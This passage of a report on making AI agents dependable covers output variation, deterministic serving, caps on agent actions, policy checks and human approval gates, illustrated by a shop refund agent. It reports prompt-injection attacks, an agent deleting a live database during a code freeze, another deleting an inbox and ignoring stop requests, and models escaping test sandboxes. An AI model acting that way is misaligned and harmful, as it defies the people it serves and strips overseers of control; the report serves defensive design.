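More recent tests also showed a good deal of variation. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (October 2026), Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues ran five models five times each on 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. They counted a task as varied if a model's five runs of it did not all end in the same band of pass, partial or fail. The share of varied tasks was 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 22% for Claude Opus 5, 24% for Muse Spark 1.2, 28% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

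The Sonnet figure also shows how uncertain such measurements are. In a separate round of five runs on 87 tasks, which included the same 50, only 25.3% of tasks varied. At that rate, about 13 of the 50 would be expected to vary, but 23 did. A company choosing between two models should give little weight to a modest gap after five runs.

In the 87-task round, too, the typical task's score hardly changed between runs, while some tasks' scores varied widely. Sonnet passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of them every time.

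Sediqin and colleagues repeated the exercise on Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a computer's command line. Results varied between runs on 27.3% to 42.4% of its 66 tasks, depending on the model. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 43 tasks on its first run but failed 21 of those at least once in five runs. Claude Opus 5.5 varied less than Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench but more on Agents' Last Exam, so newer versions were not always more consistent.

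### Deterministic serving and its cost

Engineers can also remove one source of variation, the rounding differences that arise as a server's workload changes. With deterministic serving, the same request to the same set-up always gets the same text.

Thinking Machines, which dismissed tolerating variation in outputs as "defeatism", made a model's outputs consistent by always splitting long sums in the same way. In one part of the model, a sum over 1,000 items is split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however the server schedules its work. Fixed piece sizes can leave part of the chip idle and slow the model.

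SGLang's developers adopted the method within weeks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode that also works above temperature zero. The user supplies a seed, a number that determines the random draws, and the same request with the same seed gives the same text. Because the mode is slower, LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

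Deterministic modes also slowed requests that did not need them. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, measured a server handling 11 requests at once. When one of them needed deterministic output, the server used the slow calculations for all 11, and its total output fell by 56%. The paper's alternative generates text at normal speed, rechecks it in fixed-size blocks and returns to the last matching token if the check disagrees. More than half of the requests needed no correction, and the overhead depends on how many requests ask for determinism.

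Later systems kept more of the fast calculations. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processes each prompt separately, then generates text in batches of constant size, filling empty places with dummy entries when few requests are active. Many fast routines already add numbers in a fixed order, but the output still changes because the server switches between routines as traffic changes. *DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) identifies the few settings that control that choice, tunes them for the expected traffic and fixes them in advance.

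| System | Date | Time relative to normal serving | Other deterministic modes in the same tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, first version | September 2025 | 2.1 times | – |
| Thinking Machines, improved version | September 2025 | 1.6 times | – |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | September 2025 | 1.34 times on average | – |
| CoRun | August 2026 | 1.7 times | 4.6 times |
| Detent | November 2026 | 1.04 to 1.17 times | 1.67 to 10.3 times |

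The rows use different models, machines and measures, so they don't show a single downward trend in the slowdown from determinism. SGLang's deterministic mode, for instance, looks much slower in Detent's tests than in LMSYS's own. Comparisons within each test are more informative, and they show that determinism no longer has to be slow. Detent does depend on good tuning. One model took more than four times as long with settings meant for another kind of traffic as it did with the right ones.

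Xin and colleagues also measured the effect of determinism. They gave a Qwen model 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. On an ordinary SGLang server, changing the load changed the wording of the response to 790 problems and the final answer to 33, or 2.5%. For a larger Llama model, the final answer changed on 16 problems. Accuracy was about the same with and without determinism. Small differences can matter more when an agent runs for a long time, but determinism should not be expected to improve its decisions.

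### Objections and replies

Customers rarely write the same message twice, so guaranteeing identical output for identical input has limited value. One customer may write that a lamp "arrived cracked" and another that it "came broken". A deterministic server could refund the first $100 and the second $150 every time. Rabanser and colleagues can defend their thresholds by replying that this is why they test rewording separately from consistency, but they then concede that deterministic serving solves only part of the problem. It does make the rest easier to study, because if two wordings produce different refunds and nothing else has changed, the shop can rule out chance and attribute the difference to the wording.

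An agent can also be consistently wrong, and one that fails on every run gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran agents built on four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required several searches. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 61% of the errors were on questions where the agent took at most two different paths in ten runs, compared with 25% for Llama 3.1 70B. Taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points, since a vote cannot correct a mistake that most runs share. Some of these errors were correct answers that the automatic marking rejected because of their form, but Mehta judged most of the errors checked to be real.

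Rabanser and colleagues answer that consistency should complement accuracy, not replace it. They add that repeated errors are easier to manage. If the agent always mishandles orders paid for partly with a gift card, the shop can discover this in testing and send those orders to staff. It cannot do the same with an error that might affect any order.

Mehta's results also suggest a use for disagreement between runs. When the agents answered only if three runs agreed, three of the four models were right on 87% to 88% of the questions they answered, a gain of 6 to 14 points over single runs, but they left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. The fourth, Gemini 3 Pro, gained almost nothing. For the three models that Mehta compared on this point, disagreement was a better warning of error than the agent's stated confidence, which was close to useless. A shop could have its agent propose a refund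 three times and pay only if the amounts match. However, Mehta's agents only looked things up, so the gains may not be as large for refunds.

Deployers often have no control over the servers that run their models. Most shops would rent a model from a provider and could not choose how its machines add numbers. Some reasoning models do not even let the user set the temperature. Detent's guarantee holds only for one model on one set-up with fixed settings, so a provider that changed any of these could change the output. A company that runs an open model on its own machines can now make its outputs deterministic with fairly little overhead. Other deployers have to test the model from outside, as Rabanser and colleagues did with commercial models. Those results go out of date when the provider updates the model, and the researchers recommend repeating the tests regularly.

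Variety is useful in open-ended work. A brainstorming agent that produced the same ideas every time would not be much help, and exploring several approaches may help an agent get round an obstacle. Rabanser and colleagues let each organisation drop or reweight the measures that do not suit its work. They also suggest that agents could explore during development and then follow a fixed plan once deployed. For refunds, the conflict between variety and consistency is small, because the shop can let the wording of the email vary and require only the amount to be consistent.

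A broader objection is that better models will make all of this unnecessary, since an agent that is always right is also consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this follows logically, but current agents are far from always right. They calculate that agents would become perfectly reliable within about three years if the recent trend continued in a straight line, but they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

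### A threshold for the refund agent

Rabanser and colleagues do not set a general pass mark, and the right one depends on how serious an error would be. The shop could begin with 100 past cases and have staff agree on the correct result for each. To do this, the shop would have to write down a rule for partly damaged goods. It would then run the agent on a copy of its systems where no money moves. The pass marks below are illustrative.

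| Test | Method | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency and accuracy | Each case ten times | Right result on all ten runs in at least 95 cases |
| Rewording | Five versions of each customer's message | Result changes in no more than two cases |
| Tool failures | Payment tool times out or returns an error on one call in five | No customer receives two refunds |
| Knowing when to stop | Cases with missing or contradictory information | Agent passes at least 95% to staff |
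| Serious errors | 3,000 different cases, once each | No refund above the order's value and none to the wrong customer |

Requiring the right result on all ten runs avoids rewarding an agent that is consistently wrong. The shop would examine the cases that failed. If they had something in common, such as several damaged items in one order, the shop could leave such orders to staff and give the agent the rest.

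The last test needs so many cases because serious errors should be rare. If an agent makes no such error in about 3,000 independent cases, the shop can be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. This assumes that the test cases resemble the ones customers will bring. Running 100 cases 30 times each would not be enough, because it would show little about how the agent handles other kinds of orders.

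The shop should repeat the tests whenever it edits the agent's instructions, changes a tool or learns that the provider has updated the model. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compare two versions by counting the tasks that only the first solves on every run and those that only the second does. The same comparison would show the shop which kinds of order an update had broken, even if the average score had gone up.

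Thresholds become hard to verify at the levels safety engineers expect. To show with the same confidence that serious errors occur in fewer than one case in 100,000, the shop would need about 300,000 cases without a serious error. At the one to five cents a run that Mehta reports for short research questions, the computing would cost $3,000 to $15,000. Finding 300,000 realistic cases and checking each result would be much harder. A check in the harness that rejects any refund above the order's value would prevent one kind of serious error, and nobody would have to estimate how often the agent makes it.

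## The view that limits on action matter more than predicting output

An agent's owner can limit in advance how much harm any run can do, even when nobody can predict what the agent will do on a given run. For example, a shop that can't prevent every wrong refund can still cap refunds so that the agent can't issue one for $5,000.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* advises builders to treat the model as an untrusted actor. The model is unpredictable and does not reliably separate commands from data, so text in a customer's message may redirect it (an attack called prompt injection). A check outside the model still applies whether the model's request came from randomness in its output, a vague instruction or an attacker.

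Government security agencies take a similar position. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance tells organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

Limits also make accountability easier. AWS's rules always give the same decision on the same request, so a bookkeeper could check, without re-running the agent, whether a past refund should have gone through. Somebody also has to choose each limit, and that person can answer for the losses it allows.

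### Ways to limit an agent

The usual starting point is to give an agent only the permissions its task needs. The shop's agent has to read orders and issue refunds, but it doesn't need to change prices or export the customer list. A permission can still be too broad if it names only a tool. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, point out that permission to send email doesn't limit which emails the agent sends. They would define an agent's authority by the effects its actions may have. The shop's agent might then be allowed to refund up to $200, on one order, to the card used to pay for it.

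Permissions should also expire. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend credentials (the keys or passwords that software presents to other systems) that expire when the job ends. They describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, which its owner reviewed only at launch. An attacker who took over a minor tool in the agent's workflow inherited all that access and could approve payments. By contrast, at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, the HR director issues the payroll agent a new authorisation before each monthly run, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator. The authorisation lists the records the agent may use and the most it may transfer.

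Test and live systems need separate credentials. A developer may want an agent to experiment freely on a copy of the shop's database, where mistakes do no harm. If the login for the copy also opens the real database, an experiment run at the wrong address can damage real data.

Spending caps can cover both the money an agent pays out and the cost of running it. *Token Budgets* (2026) lists 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets. *Agent Contracts* (2026) notes that a cap the harness checks only between actions cannot stop a single expensive call from exceeding it. If an agent has spent $9 of a $10 budget and its next call costs $4, the total reaches $13 before the harness halts it. Before each call, the method in *Token Budgets* reserves an upper estimate of the cost, and it refuses the call if the budget can't cover that amount. This works only if the estimate is not too low,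 prices stay the same and the provider enforces the limit on output length. Refunds are easier to cap because the request states the amount.

People can also delay an agent's actions. The shop could queue refunds overnight so that staff can cancel them in the morning, or have the agent save its emails as drafts. Few systems help much once an action has taken effect. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that the ability to reverse a bad decision was the rarest capability it covered. The ability to reverse outside effects, such as payments and deletions, was rarer still.

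Backups belong somewhere the agent cannot write. If its credentials can delete both the database and the copies, one bad command can remove everything. Restoring a backup can also erase later work. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested recovery in *Can You Undo It?* on files that someone else had changed after the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy erased the other person's changes. Merging the versions kept both sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping ones unresolved. If the shop restored last night's database, it would lose this morning's orders and still not recover money already paid.

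A stop control should cut the agent off from its tools, because the model receives a request to stop as more text, which it may not follow. IMDA advises organisations to plan how they will take a malfunctioning agent offline. Speed matters because an agent issuing a $200 refund every four seconds would pay out $30,000 if someone took ten minutes to respond. Wei and Xiong add that withdrawing an agent's authority prevents new actions but cannot recall information the agent has already sent.

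### The value of a refund cap

Suppose the shop's agent issues 10,000 refunds a month and gets 1% of them wrong. In the worst case, each of those 100 refunds is as large as the system allows, and the shop loses all of it. The errors would then cost the shop $500,000 a month if the limit is $5,000 per refund, but $20,000 if the limit is $200.

These are maximum losses, and the actual loss may be much smaller. If the typical error is an overpayment of $50, the shop loses about $5,000 a month with or without the cap. Refunds above the cap go to the manager, who may also get some of them wrong.

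The $20,000 figure depends on an error rate that the shop may not know. If every refund were wrong, the $200 cap would allow a loss of $2 million a month. A cap on the daily total limits the loss even if the shop doesn't know the error rate. If the average refund is $45, the agent normally pays out $15,000 a day, so a daily cap of $25,000 leaves room for busy days.

| Limit on the agent | Share of refunds wrong | Most the shop can lose |
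|---|---|---|
| $5,000 per refund | 1% | $500,000 a month |
| $200 per refund | 1% | $20,000 a month |
| $200 per refund | Unknown | $2,000,000 a month |
| $200 per refund and $25,000 a day | Unknown | $25,000 a day |

The daily cap protects the shop against a sudden breakdown, provided somebody notices that the agent has reached it. If nobody noticed for 30 days, the loss could reach $750,000. Small, steady overpayments might never reach the cap.

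A daily total is also harder to enforce than a limit on each refund. Suppose several copies of the agent have paid out $24,900 between them, and two copies each request an $80 refund at the same moment. If the software checks both requests before it records either, both pass and the total reaches $25,060. Wei and Xiong solve this by checking the total and reserving the money in one step that no other request can interrupt. The software then always maintains

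money reserved + money paid ≤ cap

The first request brings the total to $24,980, and the second fails. Each refund also needs an identifier that stays the same when the agent retries, so that a timeout in the payment tool does not lead to a second payment. Wei and Xiong prove that under these conditions the cap holds no matter how many agents share it, though they have not measured such a system in use. Cedar, the language AWS customers use to write their rules, omits operations that retain information about earlier requests, so the shop would have to keep the running total elsewhere.

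### Sorting actions by cost and reversibility

An agent under the tightest limits on every action would be little use, so organisations sort actions by how much harm an error would do and whether anyone could undo it. IMDA describes how Dayos, a business software company, scored each type of internal IT request on these two criteria, and on whether a person could realistically review each step, before it let an agent handle them. The agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer decides. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

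It can be hard to tell whether an action is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has seen, received or acted on the change. A completed refund doesn't meet the last two conditions because the customer already has the money and would have to agree to return it.

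They graded 536 tools on a scale from R0, for tools that only read, to R4, which covers content sent to outsiders and any call the software doesn't recognise. About 62% of the tools were R0 and 21% were R4. The grades are drafts. When one of the authors reviewed 148 of them with AI help, only 75 of the reviewer's grades matched and 67 were higher. An organisation that borrows such a list would still have to check it against its own systems.

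Reversibility is also too crude to use alone. Wei and Xiong count spending as irreversible and would require fresh human approval for every irreversible action. The shop's manager would then have to approve 10,000 refunds a month, down to $3 for a late parcel. Waghmare and Sufi treat reversibility as an addition to severity, which suits refunds better. The shop might sort its agent's actions like this:

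| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Read an order | Nothing to undo | Only orders of the customer who wrote |
| Change an order's status | Yes, if it saved the old status | Software saves the old status first |
| Refund up to $200 | Only if the customer agrees | Original card, order's value, daily total |
| Refund more than $200 | Only if the customer agrees | Manager decides |
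| Email the customer | No | Only the address on the order |
| Delete order records | Only from a backup | Agent has no such tool |

Agents with more autonomy need tighter limits. IMDA judges risk by how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. An agent that chooses its own steps is more likely to err than one that follows a set procedure, so a company that allows this can keep the risk from rising by restricting what the agent can access. MSD, a drug company, grades its agents on five levels of agency and is building automatic checks on their actions before it enables the higher levels. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would start agents on low-risk tasks and use continuous evaluation to decide when to extend or withdraw autonomy, so their approach also relies on repeated testing.

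### Checking a tool call before it runs

Many of these limits depend on checking the model's request against a policy before executing it. Neely (2026), in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, describes a demonstration by the software company ServiceNow where an agent could issue refunds under $25. An $18 refund went through, and the policy check stopped a $40 one regardless of what the model had concluded.

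Nian and colleagues tested a more general check called Aegis. It extracts the text from a tool call's inputs, scans it for signs of risk and applies the organisation's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for a person to decide. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test, which included prompt injection and attempts to leak data. It wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the check.

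The speed figures are more informative than the perfect score. The testers chose the 48 attacks, whereas a real attacker can study a check and look for something it misses. Even if the attacks had been a random sample, a perfect score on 48 would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%. The harmless calls were routine operations such as database queries and file reads, so the false alarm rate might differ for refunds. At 1.2%, the shop would hold up about 120 legitimate refunds a month.

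A test made up of attacks also doesn't cover the shop's more ordinary problem. A $150 refund that should have been $100 shows no sign of an attack, and a rule that caps refunds at $200 lets it through. Nian and colleagues claim only that such checks are practical, and say that no single layer makes agents safe.

A check also enforces any mistakes in its rules. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example rule meant to allow refunds of $500 or less, but the rule allows only amounts below $500. That mistake is harmless, but someone could just as easily type an extra zero and allow refunds of almost $5,000. AWS offers software that detects rules that conflict or allow everything, but it would presumably miss a well-formed rule with the wrong number in it.

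### Objections to relying on limits

Limits can stop useful work along with harmful work. *Parallax* (2026) measured this with another check of the same kind. The check blocked 277 of 280 attacks and none of 50 legitimate actions on its default setting. On its strictest setting, it blocked all 280 attacks but also 36% of the legitimate actions. Limits can also require people to review many harmless actions. When Waghmare and Sufi applied their policy to recordings of 1,209 harmless runs, it would have required 1,904 human decisions.

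AWS replies that firm outer limits allow an agent more freedom than a fixed script or constant human review would. This argument is persuasive for refunds, because most are small and staff can handle the rest. It is less persuasive for work such as system administration, where many useful actions are also dangerous.

Actions that are each permitted can also cause harm together. An agent with a cap of $200 per refund could refund a $600 order in three payments. A limit on total refunds per order would prevent that. Wei and Xiong describe the general problem, in which someone splits a goal into several tasks that each get a new budget. Ten tasks with $200 budgets would allow $2,000 in spending, so the cap has to apply to their total.

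Leaks of information are harder to cap than spending. An agent that may read customer records and send email can leak the records, even though each permission is reasonable on its own. Waghmare and Sufi tried a rule that holds any outgoing call once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. In recordings of successful attacks, the rule would have held the harmful action in all 29 cases where they could identify one, compared with 18 for a rule that only separates reading from writing. All 11 extra cases depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. The recordings also came from a single older model, and nobody re-ran the agents to see what they would have done after a refusal. *AgentTrust* (2026) instead looks for seven known sequences of harmful steps, so it does not cover sequences its developers did not anticipate.

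Another objection is that many supposed limits are only instructions in a prompt. In July 2025 an agent deleted a company's live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), the agent had acknowledged the instruction to leave the database alone, but no software enforced it. Supporters of limits agree, and IMDA recommends access controls in preference to prompts for the same reason.

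Limits in code can fail too. *Bounded Loops* reports that its developers found their own software was not enforcing one of its limits, although everything an operator could inspect looked correct. They now ask which test would fail if someone deleted the enforcement code. The shop could run a similar check by requesting a $201 refund on a test system and confirming that the software refuses it.

Capable agents may also find gaps that their owners missed. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes several cases from that summer in which models got out of isolated test environments. OpenAI's models exploited an unknown vulnerability, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 used an internet connection that its testers had not meant to provide. A worst-case figure is therefore only as reliable as the limit behind it. When the stakes are high, it is worth adding a second, independent limit, such as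 a cap that the shop's payment company applies to the whole account.

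## The view that a person should approve consequential actions

A cap on refunds limits what the shop can lose, but it doesn't determine whether a customer with a cracked lamp deserves $350. Supporters of human approval want a person to judge that before the shop pays. The agent proposes the refund, the harness holds it at an approval gate, and the manager allows or refuses it.

Requiring approval, like setting a cap, works even if nobody can predict what the agent will do. It also gives the shop someone who can answer for the outcome. An accountant can ask the manager why the shop paid $350 and expect a reason, because the manager considered the payment when approving it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that legal regimes for data and AI also rely on human oversight.

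Like other limits, the approval requirement has to be built into the software. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and did not stop when told to.

Even a working approval gate helps accountability only if the shop can later show what the manager approved and the manager can usually tell a bad request from a good one. Engineers have workable designs for recording approvals, but the evidence on how well reviewers spot bad requests is much less encouraging.

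### Why a logged click is weak evidence

Suppose the shop's log records that the manager approved a refund at 10:42. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guarded Commits* that an entry such as "Alice approved" does not show what she approved. It may leave out the photographs the manager looked at and the version of the refund rules in force that morning. If the agent changed the amount from $350 to $450 after the manager clicked, the log could show an approval followed by a payment, with no sign of the change.

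A request can also mislead the reviewer even if it never changes. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows the reviewer that approving it would allow what the user prohibited.

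Before agents, the person who approved a software change typically also held the login used to make it. Now an agent may hold that login while a person reviews the change elsewhere, so the agent can make the change without approval.

### How a guarded commit works

Bindschaedler and colleagues turn the approval into something that software must check at the moment of action. Their design has a ledger, which accepts new records but never alters old ones, and an adapter, a small program that alone can carry out the action. For the $350 refund, it would work like this:

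1. When the task starts, the software notes which version of the shop's refund policy applies and what the ledger contains.
2. A validator examines the plan for the task and confirms that every route to a payment passes through the required approval.
3. The manager sees a fixed bundle of evidence, such as the order, the customer's message and the photographs, and then approves, edits or rejects the refund.
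4. The software adds a record to the ledger with the decision, the evidence, the manager's identity, the policy version and a hash of the approved refund. A hash is a short code computed from some content, so a refund of $450 would produce a different code.
5. The adapter compares this record with the refund that the agent is now trying to make.

The adapter pays only if four conditions hold:

- **Coverage.** The route that the agent actually took includes the kind of approval which that route requires. An approval on a different branch of the plan does not count.
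- **Same rules.** The manager decided under the policy version and ledger contents that the software noted at the start.
- **Same action.** The refund matches the hash in the record. If the manager edited the amount, the record covers the original, the edit and the result, and the adapter pays only the result.
- **Valid shortcuts.** The software may reuse an earlier decision only if the policy is the same, the evidence is equivalent and the earlier reviewer's credentials are still good enough. It must also write a new record for the new case. An automatic rule may replace the manager only if the checks attached to that rule pass.

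If any condition fails, the adapter blocks the payment, and the manager may have to review it again.

This works only if the agent cannot pay customers without the adapter, so the adapter must hold the key to the payment system and the agent must have no copy. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with the user's own logins within reach, so an agent there could act without approval. They leave that problem to whoever deploys the system. If the key is safe, an attacker who takes over the agent can prevent payments but cannot forge an approval.

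Other designs tie the approval to the action more simply. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), the approver signs the specific action using the technology behind passkey logins. *Bounded Agents* (2026) requires a single-use approval for one exact action in one session whenever a score for the action's possible impact passes a threshold.

To test guarded commits, Bindschaedler and colleagues rebuilt the records from 271,035 past cases: 33,056 code changes written by agents, 236,532 machine translations that people checked before publication, and 1,447 cases from a writing assistant. The replay reproduced the hash in all 252,386 cases where the source data included the final item. The researchers also generated 999 artificial plans, some with a missing approval, the wrong kind of approval or an unguarded route. The validator accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one.

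The tests show that software can build such records from real work and that the validator finds the faults its designers put in, but not that a real agent would fail to get past the adapter. The source data contained no proof of any reviewer's credentials, so the researchers had to make some up to test the credential check. The researchers also did not compare their design with an approval system already in use, such as GitHub's rules for protected code, so nobody knows how many bad actions the design would stop that existing systems let through.

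In the replay, one rule let short, apparently low-risk translations skip human review if they passed automatic checks. This removed another 8.2% of reviews, but the outcome differed from the recorded human decision in roughly 63% of those cases. The ledger linked these differences to the rule. A shop that wanted to let some refunds skip the manager could first test its shortcut on past decisions in the same way.

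A valid record still doesn't establish that the reviewer decided correctly, as Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge. It could preserve a careless approval perfectly.

### Whether reviewers catch errors

The best way to measure a reviewer is to plant errors and count how many the reviewer stops. The largest such experiment on agents is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers use the coding agent in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They refused the command in 143 sessions. An automated check, which Anthropic sells as part of the product, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about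 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether programmers fix errors that require some thought. They gave 36 programmers six short tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code passed the available checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed just 28 of 71 of these defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

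Yan had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions on agents' requests, half of which would have broken the user's instructions. They split the volunteers into four groups of 20 and showed each group a different amount of information.

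| Experiment | Reviewers | Errors to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Hidden defects in a third of tasks | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | Forbidden actions, half of all requests | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside software | 7 unrequested actions out of 18 | 60% |
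| Hossain and colleagues, fullest prompt | 20 volunteers | Forbidden actions, half of all requests | 76% |

These experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly, but reviewers did worst where errors were rarest. That is worrying because errors should be rare in a working system. In this respect, Anthropic's experiment, which had one bad command among many harmless ones, is closer to real use than an experiment where half the requests are bad.

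The experiment is also less realistic because the testers were not working on their own code and would lose nothing if it broke. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The evidence for the bias was much weaker or absent where experts did something close to their real job. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly criticizes most experiments on oversight for using artificial checking tasks. A manager who knows the shop's products and has to account for its money may well catch more than 13.6% of bad refunds. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval with its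 own automated check.

Reviewers often don't realize they have missed a problem. In the programming experiment, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they missed. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, so time spent was a better indicator of success than confidence. Seeing an obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects on the task right after an obvious failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty.

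*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in three studies, each with 12 people checking the work of a web-browsing agent. When the task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, the person and agent together got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. The researchers conclude that the usual practice of listing and summarising an agent's steps creates an "illusion of accountability".

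Supervision can still help. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had participants use manipulatively designed websites themselves and watch recordings of an agent using such websites. Watching an agent helped people avoid the manipulation, although their attention tended to narrow to whatever the agent was doing. Even at the 60% rate in Yan's experiment, requiring approval let the average participant stop four of the seven unrequested actions.

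### How often people approve in practice

Usage data suggest that many people find approval gates tiresome. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's August 2026 figures. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe. If 1% of requests were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. The fall in the testers' catch rate from 17% to 5% is better evidence of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because they have approved so many.

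Many users turn off approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have at some point either used that mode or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Some of the increase may be justified trust in a tool that has worked well.

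Skipping approval has led to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision, for example by showing a command to run a script but not what the script would do. These reports don't measure how often approval prevents damage, because people don't file a report when a prompt works.

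### What 300 approvals a day would let through

Suppose the shop sent every refund to the manager, about 300 a day, and the agent got 1% of them wrong. That makes three bad refunds. If the manager catches 60%, the rest still go out:

300 × 1% × (1 − 60%) = 1.2 errors a day

Over a 30-day month, the shop would pay about 36 wrong refunds, each with the manager's approval. If the manager's catch rate were 13.6%, as it was for Anthropic's testers, the shop would pay about 78, only slightly fewer than with no reviewer.

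The reviews also take time. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the typical decision took 16 seconds with an ordinary prompt and 39 seconds with a full log of the agent's actions. At those speeds, reviewing 300 refunds would take about 80 minutes or more than three hours. With the most informative prompt, reviewers also refused 14% of legitimate requests. At that rate, the manager would turn down about 42 legitimate refunds a day, though people who saw fewer bad requests would probably refuse less often.

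A shop could get the same protection from far fewer reviews. Suppose a sorting rule picks out 30 of the 300 refunds, including two of the three bad ones. In three hours, a manager could spend six minutes on each. If that were enough time to catch 90% of the errors among them, the manager would stop 1.8 errors a day, and 1.2 would get through, as before. But if the rule picked out only one of the three bad refunds, 2.1 errors a day would get through.

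### The moral crumple zone

The manager's name is on every refund that turns out wrong, whatever the catch rate. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares an operator who takes the blame for an automated system's failure to a car's crumple zone, the part that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator, however, protects the technology rather than the driver, and appears to be at fault even though other people had at least as much control.

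Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators thought too much water was flowing and shut off emergency pumps, which made the meltdown worse. Their control room had no direct indicator of the water level in one of the main tanks, and the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident. Newspapers reported that human error was to blame.

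The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 killed 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the nose when they should have lowered it. News coverage focused on the pilots, even though Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them on other aircraft. Heavy automation had also left the two junior pilots with less practice flying by hand. Under American aviation rules, the pilot in command remains directly responsible for the aircraft no matter how much of the flying is automated.

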